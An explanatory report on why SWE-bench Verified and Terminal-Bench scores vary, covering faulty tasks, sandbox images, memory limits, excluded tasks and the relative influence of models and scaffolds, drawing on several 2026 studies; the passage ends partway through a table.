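Liu and colleagues doubt that faulty tasks are the main reason agents fail. They looked at 51 tasks that none of the top ten agents had solved. OpenAI's reviewers had rated 33% of these in 2024 as taking more than an hour, and only 14% as taking less than 15 minutes. Of the 285 tasks that all ten agents solved, 49% were rated as taking less than 15 minutes. These ratings predate all ten agents, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the unsolved tasks are mostly just harder.

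But a task can be both hard and faulty. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 58% of the tasks rated at over an hour, compared with 13% of those rated at under 15 minutes. Flagged tasks had much lower resolve rates than unflagged tasks of similar difficulty. In the easiest group, the top 30 agents solved an average of 41% of the flagged tasks and 93% of the rest. Aggarwal and Hu also flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 agents solved. There is therefore little reason to think the tests were fair based on difficulty ratings alone.

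### How can a model score above 83.6%?

Suppose that OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks were truly impossible without inside knowledge. The highest score that an agent could honestly reach would then be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%, just under this ceiling. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported four models above it, including Mythos 5, which averaged 95.5% over five trials, or about 478 solved tasks per trial. Even if Mythos 5 solved all of the other 418 tasks every time, it must have passed about 60 of the 82 faulty ones per trial. Claude Opus 5 missed only 15 tasks in Vals AI's test, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones.

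The 82 tasks are therefore not all impossible. OpenAI already had evidence of this at the time of the audit, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If those 31 were among the 82, the highest achievable score was at least 89.8%.

Many of the tasks may be faulty but solvable. A narrow test rejects some correct patches and accepts others, and an agent can often work out the expected detail from the surrounding code or the project's conventions. The top 30 agents solved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. Both judges flagged four tasks in the validation set that had seemed fine, because their tests depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the order of a list or the exact text of an error message. Nearly all the top agents passed these four, so they tend to make the same choices as the original developers. An agent may pass a wide test by doing more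 than the issue asks. For example, an agent that extended nthroot_mod to composite moduli and fixed its other known bugs could pass sympy-18199 without seeing the other two issues.

An agent could also make a lucky guess. This is plausible if there are only two sensible options, such as storing 255 as a number or as text, but less so if the agent has to guess both the name of a function and the file it belongs in. To reach its average, Mythos 5 would have had to guess correctly in about 73% of its attempts at the 82 tasks, even if it never failed any other task. Luck might account for some of its passes on the 82 tasks, but probably not most.

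The remaining possibility is that the models remember the fixes from their training data, which is how OpenAI interprets GPT-5.2's 31 successes.

Repeated runs would help separate luck from the other explanations, because an agent that guesses should pass a task in some runs and fail it in others. They would not distinguish memory from inference, since either could produce the same answer every time. To tell those two apart, Aggarwal and Hu suggest prompting models for the hidden detail, first with only the issue and then with the repository as well, and comparing models with different release dates. If a model produces get_annotation only after reading pylint's code, it probably inferred the name. If it produces the name without the code, memory is more likely, although a name this natural could still be a guess.

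They also propose adding the missing requirement to the issue and measuring how many more tasks the agents then solve. If an agent still fails with the requirement stated, the task is probably too hard for it.

Fairer tests would make little difference to the scores of the best 2026 models. Even if all 15 of Opus 5's failed patches were correct, its score would rise by only 3 percentage points. The agents that could lose up to 12 points in Aggarwal and Hu's analysis originally scored between about 71% and 79%.

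## How do the sandbox image and computing resources change the score?

A correct patch can fail because a library in the container has the wrong version, a test can't reach a website, or the container runs out of memory. Evaluators usually leave out tasks they can't run reliably, which could move a score by up to 4.6 percentage points but probably moves it much less. Memory also affects what an agent can do while it works. When Anthropic gave agents five times as much memory, their SWE-bench scores rose by about 1.5 points.

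### Building the image

The SWE-bench code includes scripts that build each sandbox image from source. For the task django-13371, one script installs Python 3.6 and a long list of libraries. Another copies the Django repository, resets it to the version just before the fix, and installs it.

Epoch AI found that SWE-bench's build files generally don't specify exact library versions. For example, the entry "asgiref >= 3.3.2" accepts version 3.3.2 or anything later. The installer chooses a version when the script runs, so two evaluators who run the same script a year apart can get different containers. If a library has disappeared or moved to another address, the build fails. This may happen more often as time passes, since some of the issues date from 2015.

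Old software also makes the images harder to change. Epoch AI's engineer set the option PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR to 1 to stop pip, Python's package installer, from keeping copies of its downloads, and some images then failed to build. The oldest tasks use old versions of Python, which come with old versions of pip, and pip versions before 19 crash on that value. In those versions, setting the option to 0 turns the copies off.

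Evaluators can download finished images instead of rebuilding them. Epoch AI published images for 2,290 of the 2,294 original tasks, including all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. It also moved steps common to many tasks, such as copying the repository, into shared image layers. This reduced the Verified images from 189 to 30 GiB, and Epoch AI could then run the whole benchmark in 62 to 73 minutes on one machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory.

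These images are for x86-64 processors, the type in most servers. For arm64 processors, which recent Apple laptops use, Epoch AI provided only 1,819 of the 2,294 images and had not tested them.

### How often does the environment change a verdict?

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, retested 1,929 stored patches to see whether they would get the same results. The patches came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own agent and tries the new versions on SWE-bench Verified. No agent ran during the retests, so the experiment measures only how the environment affects grading. Each patch's tests ran three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core, always with 8 GiB of memory and no network.

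Only two of the 1,929 patches gave mixed results across the three runs with four cores, and only those two had a different usual result with a slower processor. Both are for sphinx-10466, which seems to have a flaky test, one that can pass or fail on the same code. None of the 11,574 runs hit the time limit or ran out of memory.

For 23 patches (1.2%), the new results consistently differed from the ones recorded originally:

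- Nine were for two Sphinx tasks with tests that fetch a web page. The original runs had a network connection and the new ones did not.
- Seven were for an Astropy task whose list of required tests had changed in the meantime.
- Seven were for a Django task. Ding and colleagues did not find the cause, and the difference disappeared on a second machine.

Repeating the test with images rebuilt in October 2026, instead of the September 2025 ones, changed the majority result for 16 patches, or 0.83%. Even if every change went in the same direction, the score on a 500-task run would shift by only about four tasks.

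These effects are small, but the patches cover only 200 tasks from Astropy, Django and Sphinx. Matplotlib might be less stable. Many of its images install many extra programs for typesetting and video, and OpenAI leaves out more tasks from Matplotlib than from any other project.

### Checking the environment with the gold patch

An evaluator can find many of these faults by submitting the gold patches, since any gold patch that fails points to a problem with the environment or the grader. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that, in a home-made evaluator, the gold patch failed on 23 of the 50 SWE-bench tasks in its sample, so no agent could have been expected to score much above 54%.

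The evaluator ran every project's tests with pytest, which doesn't work for Django and SymPy. On three other tasks, pytest printed its results in colour, and the colour codes caused parsing errors. The official command for Astropy turns the colours off. On seven tasks, the test names pytest generated no longer matched those on SWE-bench's lists. The final version of the experiment dropped Django and SymPy and used 55 tasks whose gold patches passed.

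Even when the gold patch passes, other correct patches may be unable to run. Ding and colleagues found examples in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. Some of its tasks are written in Go, and their tests may need to download the libraries that a patch uses. An evaluator who wants to block the network can store libraries in the image beforehand, but if they store only the ones the gold patch needs, a correct patch that uses others can't run.

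Ding and colleagues built such a store for 11 Go tasks whose gold patches change the version of a library. All 11 gold patches passed, but six of 15 AI-written patches that had passed the official tests failed. On one task, three models had each used a library version that was not in the store. All six patches passed once Ding and colleagues added the missing libraries.

They chose these 11 tasks because they expected trouble, so the result doesn't show how common such trouble is. In a broader sample, switching off the network alone made none of 59 accepted Go patches fail. An evaluator who blocks the network to stop agents from looking up the answer should test some accepted patches as well as the gold ones.

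### Which tasks count towards the score?

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly because some tests in the original benchmark could fail depending on the operating system or Python version, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains. OpenAI still left 23 of the 500 tasks out of its own evaluation because their solutions did not reliably pass on its machines, and *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists them. Seven are from matplotlib and four from Sphinx, including the flaky sphinx-10466. Only two are from Django, although Django makes up nearly half of the benchmark.

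How much this matters depends on how the model would have done on the missing tasks. If an evaluator leaves out m of the 500 tasks, and the model solves a share p of the remaining tasks and would have solved a share q of the missing ones, the reported score exceeds the score on all 500 by

(m / 500) × (p − q).

The shift is largest when the model solves all of one group and none of the other. This gives the following limits:

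| Evaluator | Tasks counted | Tasks left out | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
| Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Anthropic, from Claude 4 on | 500 | 0 | none |

The actual shift is usually much smaller. GPT-5 Mini, which solves about 60% of the benchmark, shifts by 0.1 points, which implies that it solved 9 or 10 of the 16 tasks missing from Epoch AI's version. Epoch AI notes that 11 of the 16 had at least one successful run on the public mini-SWE-agent ranking. If a very strong model solved those 11 and all 484 other tasks, it would score 99% on the full benchmark and 100% on Epoch AI's version, a difference of one point.

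Some evaluators report a second score that counts the missing tasks as failures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives the model's score as 54.6%, or 52.1% if it gets no credit for the 23 missing tasks. The same calculation would lower GPT-5's score from 74.9% to 71.5%, while solving all 23 would have raised it to 76.1%. Counting the tasks as failures is cautious, but it penalises a model for faults in the evaluator's equipment.

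OpenAI left out the same 23 tasks for both models, so the omission doesn't affect a comparison between them. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI also used 477 tasks for o3 and o4-mini. Comparisons between companies are less exact. For instance, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* gives scores on all 500 tasks for Claude 4 models but on 477 for OpenAI's models.

Leaving out a few tasks matters more when the best models have similar scores. By September 2026, seven models had scored 95% or more in Vals AI's ranking, so a shift of one point could change their order. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in Vals AI's test, so at most 15 tasks were impossible to pass on its machines.

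### Does more memory help an agent?

Agents need memory to install software, run programs and run the project's tests. Whoever sets up the containers decides how much memory each one gets, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much this choice affects the score.

Most of the experiments used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the recommended resources but stopped it as soon as it used more. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

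Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from exactly the recommended resources to no limit, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

Looser resource limits prevent crashes. The share of attempts that ended in an infrastructure error fell from 5.8% with the strictest limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. But moving from the strictest limit to three times the recommended resources changed the score by no more than chance would explain. Most of the agents that crashed were not on their way to a correct solution, so they still failed when they had more resources.

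Anthropic found that above the threefold limit, agents could also use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large libraries, starting demanding programs and running test suites that need a lot of memory. The error rate fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had led to a solved task, that would not explain about 2 points of the gain.

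One task, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory. The limit can therefore change which AI model does better, so adding the same number of points to every score can't correct for it.

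The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Anthropic ran 227 problems 10 times each at several memory settings, from a baseline amount to five times as much. The score rose with each increase in memory and ended 1.54 percentage points higher. That is about 35 more solved attempts out of 2,270, or about 8 tasks in a set of 500. Anthropic had expected this smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

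Anthropic does not state the baseline amount of memory or give a significance test for the SWE-bench result, though the steady rise is some evidence that it was not chance. It also doesn't report how much of the gain came from fewer crashes and how much from new methods. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that grading needs few resources, which would mean that most of the gain comes from the agent's work rather than from grading. But they varied the processor and not the memory, so this is only a guess.

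Time limits can have a similar effect, because the agent gets less done before its time runs out when the model responds slowly. Anthropic has noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model is busier at some hours, but it has not measured the size of this variation.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. It bases this mainly on Terminal-Bench, where moderate changes in resources moved the score by almost 2 points, on top of ordinary variation between runs. Differences in memory alone would probably change a SWE-bench score by less than 3 points.

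### Setting a fair limit

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to each task's container and a higher limit at which the system stops the container. For instance, a container might be guaranteed 2 GB of memory and stopped only at 6 GB. The gap leaves room for short peaks in memory use, and the upper limit prevents agents from gaining an advantage through unlimited resources.

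To choose the upper limit, the evaluator runs the benchmark at both amounts and checks that the scores differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources passed this check and removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. Other benchmarks may need a different multiple, so Anthropic suggests evaluators report the one they used.

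Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight tasks had not provided enough resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Another nine relied on something from the internet that had changed since the benchmark was built. The benchmark used stored, prebuilt images to prevent such changes, but an image can't preserve what an agent or a test downloads later. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most from the new version, at 12.1%, though this figure also reflects corrections to unclear instructions.

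The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the time, processing power and memory for tasks in version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with far more of each than the tasks needed, then chose settings that did not affect the final results. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, ran the calibration experiments. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or outputs that exceed the length limit.

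The team also adopted a rule for version numbers. Evaluators can regrade their existing results if a change affects only the grader, but they have to rerun the agent if the change affects the resources available to it, because the old and new scores are no longer comparable.

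## How much of a score comes from the scaffold rather than the model?

The same model can score 10 or 15 percentage points higher in one scaffold than in another, although many published comparisons also change other things. Two papers reach different conclusions about whether the scaffold matters more than the model, but their results are compatible because they compared different ranges of models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three similar models and measured almost eight times as much variance between scaffolds as between models. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used leaderboard runs from almost three years of rapid progress and attributed about 81% of the variance in agents' ability to the model and 14% to the scaffold.

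### Which settings matter?

A coding agent's prompt includes instructions on how to proceed as well as what to fix. Epoch AI's scaffold, for example, shows the model its remaining token budget after every turn. The wording hardly matters on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the average score stayed between 74% and 80%, and repeat runs with identical settings varied about as much. Epoch AI expects a larger effect on coding agents but gives no figure for the prompt alone.

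Tools affect how well the model can read and edit the code. SWE-agent, the larger scaffold that preceded mini-SWE-agent, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors, and a command for searching a directory. Brand and Denain consider these better than ordinary shell commands. But some of the models they tested often failed to call the tools correctly, which made the attempt fail. This may explain much of why DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of tasks with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Agentless has the model locate the fault, repair it and check the repair in fixed steps, so the model doesn't have to choose its own tools.

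A scaffold with more tools isn't necessarily better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python. The same model solved four more tasks, for a score of 77.6%, in OpenHands, which adds file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python session.

Context handling matters most when the model's context window is small. Each command adds text to the conversation, and a long test log can leave little space for anything else. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using a small Qwen model with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. In the plain configuration, the conversation grew until it filled the window, and the run then stopped even if the patch was unfinished. The other configuration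 shortened older tool results to their beginning and end once the window was half full, keeping the newest four whole. In one Django task, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

The plain configuration solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72, a gain of 17 percentage points. With a context window of 262,144 tokens, the two solved similar numbers of tasks. The second configuration also warned the model when it kept repeating a failed command and corrected a few predictable command errors, so Lewis's experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from shortening. The gain was also not statistically significant when Lewis compared whole repositories rather than individual tasks and corrected for multiple tests.

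The rule for grading attempts that run out of tokens, steps or time can also change a score considerably. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of SWE-bench Pro, gave each agent 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of the 642 tasks, but 65 of those attempts still passed. Counting unfinished attempts as failures would have lowered its score from 94.9% to about 85%.

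Reasoning effort controls how much computation the model spends on an answer. It is a model setting rather than a scaffold setting, but the evaluator chooses it and often doesn't report it. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that it can change the results even when the model's name and the agent's code stay the same. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent scored 74.4% with medium reasoning and 76.8% with extended thinking. The programming interface that connects the scaffold to the model can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses interface.

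### Several attempts, one submission

Some scaffolds let the model attempt a task several times and then choose which patch to submit. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 60% chance of producing a correct patch and the scaffold makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one patch is correct is 93.6%. The scaffold can only score that high if it always recognises a correct patch. If it chooses at random, it scores 60%. A real scaffold falls somewhere in between, because it may run the project's existing tests on each patch or have a model compare the candidates, but it can't see the hidden tests.

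In practice, attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands an issue once will probably misunderstand it again. The formula therefore overstates the benefit on many tasks.

Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Part of the gain probably comes from selecting among several attempts, and they note that the method costs more. Guo and colleagues cite candidate selection as one reason developers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models are 2 to 4 points above the best results from open-source scaffolds.

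A developer can also tune a scaffold on the benchmark itself. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven scaffolds with each of three models and reports that scores differ substantially between scaffolds running the same model. Meta-Harness, an automated method for rewriting scaffolds, raised one scaffold's scores with all three models, but it used feedback from the same tasks that later produced the scores. *Claw-SWE-Bench* therefore excludes those gains from any fair comparison.

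### The same model in different scaffolds

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It concludes that the scaffold affects the score more than any other choice in setting up the benchmark, and that weaker models are especially sensitive to it. The table gives more examples, mostly from Guo and colleagues' survey. The figures for xAI's Grok 4 come from Zhang and colleagues.

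| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.2% (SWE-agent with extra tools) | 10.4 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (xAI's scaffold) | about 13–16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.4% (SWE-agent with extra tools) | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 73.2% (SWE-agent with extra tools) | 5.6 |
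| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9% (Anthropic's scaffold) | 4.1 |

Score gaps between scaffolds tend to be smaller for stronger models. Stronger models may need less help from a scaffold, but they also leave fewer tasks unsolved, so a better scaffold can add less to their scores.

None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. Guo and colleagues warn that model versions, reasoning settings and the number of retries differ between sources. GPT-5, for example, scored 65.0% in mini-SWE-agent with medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI reported 74.9% using its own set-up and leaving out 23 tasks. The scaffold therefore explains only part of the gap of almost 10 points. Bulut found that the public file for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 52.8% run marks 89.8% of the tasks as unsolved. The file is evidently broken, so nobody can use it to check which tasks the run solved.

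Epoch AI also changed several things at once in February 2026, when it replaced its scaffold, sandbox images and token limits in a single upgrade. Scores rose significantly when it retested important models. Epoch AI doesn't say how much each change contributed, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the scaffold. The rise does show that scores from before and after the upgrade are not comparable, even though Epoch AI produced both sets for the same models.

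### The case for the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, which take many steps of tool use and error recovery, the choice of scaffold often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model, and sometimes much more. Their claim applies to models of roughly equal ability.

Zhang and colleagues reason that the model works only from the text the scaffold assembles at each step and has no other memory of the run. If a command fails or an important file drops out of the context, the model can respond only if the scaffold passes on that information. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but in their view it can't make up for missing feedback.

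The success of mini-SWE-agent limits this argument. A command line already lets a model run tests, read the errors and look at files again, and Claude Opus 5 solved nearly all the tasks that way in Vals AI's test. A scaffold may need to give the model a basic way to get feedback, but not much else.

To measure the two influences, Zhang and colleagues define two averages. Scaffold variance is the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds, averaged over the models. Model variance is the variance of the scores within one scaffold, averaged over the scaffolds. They also divide the total variance into three parts:

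total variance = variance of the models' average scores + variance of the scaffolds' average scores + interaction.

The interaction is the part of a score that depends on the particular combination of model and scaffold. It is zero if switching scaffolds changes every model's score by the same amount.

They state in advance what would refute them. If an experiment ran several comparable models in several scaffolds on long tasks, and the average model variance exceeded the average scaffold variance, their thesis would be false for that setting. They ran such an experiment themselves on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each combination:

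| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal scaffold kept the whole conversation in chronological order and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarised old steps, retrieved relevant earlier ones, offered fewer tools and retried after temporary errors. The full scaffold also ran checks after each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

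Scaffold variance averaged 18.48 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the average model variance of 2.37. The three-part formula attributes 88% of the total variance in the nine scores to the scaffold, 3% to the model and 9% to the interaction between them. Switching scaffolds also changed which model scored higher in six of the nine comparisons of two models on two scaffolds, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of 0.5 points, which is one solved attempt out of 200.

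Zhang and colleagues conclude from the logs that runs with the minimal scaffold often reached a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full scaffold caught more failed edits and useless test commands before submission. The researchers can't tell which setting helped most, because more than a dozen changed between the two scaffolds.

The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on what Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked three models that were within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard, which keeps model variance low, and included a deliberately bare scaffold, which makes scaffold variance high. Without that scaffold, the ratio drops to about 3.3, so scaffold variance is still larger than model variance. They do not claim that 7.8 holds generally.

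The scores are also surprisingly low. GPT-5.4 reached at most 63.5% here, but Guo and colleagues list it at 78.2% in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks. The 100-task sample had almost the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues limited agents to 50 steps and each response to 4,096 tokens, which may have made the models depend more on good context management. If so, the scaffold would matter less under looser limits, as it did in Lewis's experiment.

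### The case for the model

Bulut analysed 166 runs from the public leaderboard, submitted between October 2023 and September 2026. Each run has a result for every task, which gives 83,000 results. The analysis used item response theory, which exam boards use to separate candidates' ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the agents are the candidates and the tasks are the questions.

For each agent and task, Bulut's statistical model has the form

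log(P / (1 − P)) = average + model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty,

where P is the probability that the agent solves the task. The left side is the log-odds of success. It is 0 when the chance is 50%, about 1 when it is 73%, and about −1 when it is 27%. The sum of the model, scaffold and pair effects is the agent's ability.

The model effect is the same in every scaffold, and the scaffold effect is the same for every model. The pair effect is what remains. It may reflect a scaffold that suits one model especially well, but it also includes chance and any differences the labels don't show, such as a newer scaffold version or a larger budget.

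Across all 166 runs, the model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the specific pairing of the two for 9%. Bulut does not trust this split because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. If a company submits a single run that combines its own model with its own scaffold, a high score could be due to either, and nothing in the run shows which. The statistical model then divides the credit according to its general assumptions.

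Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the part of the leaderboard where every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. This left only 35 runs, with 10 models and 10 scaffolds.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| The 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| 95% intervals for the 35 runs | 54–93% | 2–39% | 2–14% |

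The intervals are wide. In the crossed runs, Bulut could not rule out a general scaffold effect of zero (p = 0.11). The evidence for a pair effect was much stronger (p < 0.001), although that effect includes chance and hidden version differences.

The result is similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a second benchmark with more data, where more than half of the models appear in several scaffolds. Bulut attributes 88% of the variance in its scores to the model, 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the particular combination of the two.

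Bulut also tested how well these effects predict the score of a new combination of model and scaffold. The test used 36 held-out runs on SWE-bench Verified whose model and scaffold each appeared in the remaining data, but never together. The predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Using the average of the same model's other runs as the prediction gave an error of 7.2 points, so scaffold information did not improve the prediction. On Terminal-Bench, it reduced the average error slightly, from 4.9 points to 4.1.

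Variance is based on squared differences, so the scaffold's 14% share understates its influence relative to the model's. In the crossed runs, the typical difference between scaffolds, measured by the standard deviation, is about 40% as large as that between models. If an agent solves a task half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise its chance to about 72%. Bulut therefore advises users to test a model in the scaffold they plan to use.

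These results all come from runs that teams chose to submit. A team may spend months adapting its scaffold to one model, so its result gives little evidence of how the scaffold would perform with another. Bulut does not claim that the effects are causal.

### Does the best scaffold depend on the model?

Liu and colleagues analysed an earlier version of the same leaderboard and attributed more to the scaffold. For models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. The largest gap was 29.8 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds.

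That range probably covers two versions of the model, both called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lowest result, 168 tasks, matches a SWE-agent run that Guo and colleagues date to 20 June 2024, while most of their other entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet use the October 2024 version. The scaffolds also changed. EPAM, a software company, submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and then 314 tasks. Across the five combinations with repeat submissions, the median difference was 5.4 points, so some of the gap between two scaffolds would appear even if the same scaffold were submitted twice.

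Liu and colleagues then tested whether one scaffold's advantage over another was the same for different models. They made nine comparisons, each with two models and two scaffolds. In six, the advantage differed significantly between the two models after correction for multiple tests.

Which scaffold scores higher can depend on the model, and the clearest example is EPAM's agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it averaged about 53%, slightly ahead of Agentless at 50.8%. With GPT-4o, it scored only about 26%, while Agentless reached 38.8%. No single correction for the scaffold could therefore make these four scores comparable.

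*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models on 45 SWE-bench tasks, each run four times. OpenAI's Codex CLI gave the best average for a DeepSeek and a Qwen model, while OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, was best for MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7. A developer's own scaffold is not always the best choice for its model. Gorinova and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 in nine scaffolds on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, with scores ranging from 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code to 79.8%.

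Bulut accepts that such interactions exist but considers them small overall. In 15 comparisons of two models run in the same two scaffolds, the models' order reversed twice, both times with small gaps. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because whether EPAM's agent or Agentless scores higher depends on the model, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats GPT-4o in both. The best scaffold can thus depend strongly on the model even when the ranking of the models is fairly stable.

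### Small differences in accuracy, large ones in cost

Two experiments from 2026 ran the same models in several scaffolds under matched conditions and found mostly small differences in accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate benchmark of command-line tasks. For a given model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. The 8-point gap amounts to four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points.

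Token use differed far more. With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. The two took a similar number of turns, so the difference came from the tokens used per turn.

Some of the difference in token use may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's total works out at about 13,000 tokens per attempt, or roughly 700 per turn, which is very little for an agent that would normally resend the whole conversation to the model at each turn. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes, but they regard the ratio as robust because it uses the totals that each scaffold reports.

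The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or reached its limit of 40 turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These patterns were similar for both models, so they probably come from the scaffolds.

Dan and colleagues ran a larger experiment on their revised version of SWE-bench Pro, with 642 tasks, three models and three scaffolds. One scaffold, Mini-SWE-agent, stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, have no such limit and add tools for reading, searching and editing.

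| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The scaffold made almost no difference to accuracy for the two stronger models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 did use fewer tokens per solved task in Pi (1.3 million) than in mini-SWE-agent (2.6 million), while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. Inkling, the weakest model, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two.

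Small technical faults also affected the results. Pi and OpenCode would not install on some of the older sandbox images until Dan and colleagues added missing system software. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt part of a program with its scaffold's version of Node (software that runs JavaScript). The grader used a different version and crashed, so these attempts counted as failures.

Dan and colleagues attribute 32% of the variation in individual results to the task, 2.65% to the model, 0.29% to the scaffold and 0.36% to the combination of model and scaffold. The remaining 65% is variation between runs that none of these explains. The model accounts for 80% of the variation left after excluding the task and this unexplained part, the scaffold for 9% and the combination for 11%, which is close to Bulut's result for the crossed runs.

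### Why the studies disagree

A variance share depends on which models and scaffolds are included, so it can change a great deal even if a scaffold's effect stays the same. In the invented example below, two models run in scaffolds X and Y, and Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the shares.

| Case | Model A in X and Y | Model B in X and Y | Model share | Scaffold share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
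| 1. Two similar models | 70%, 76% | 72%, 78% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
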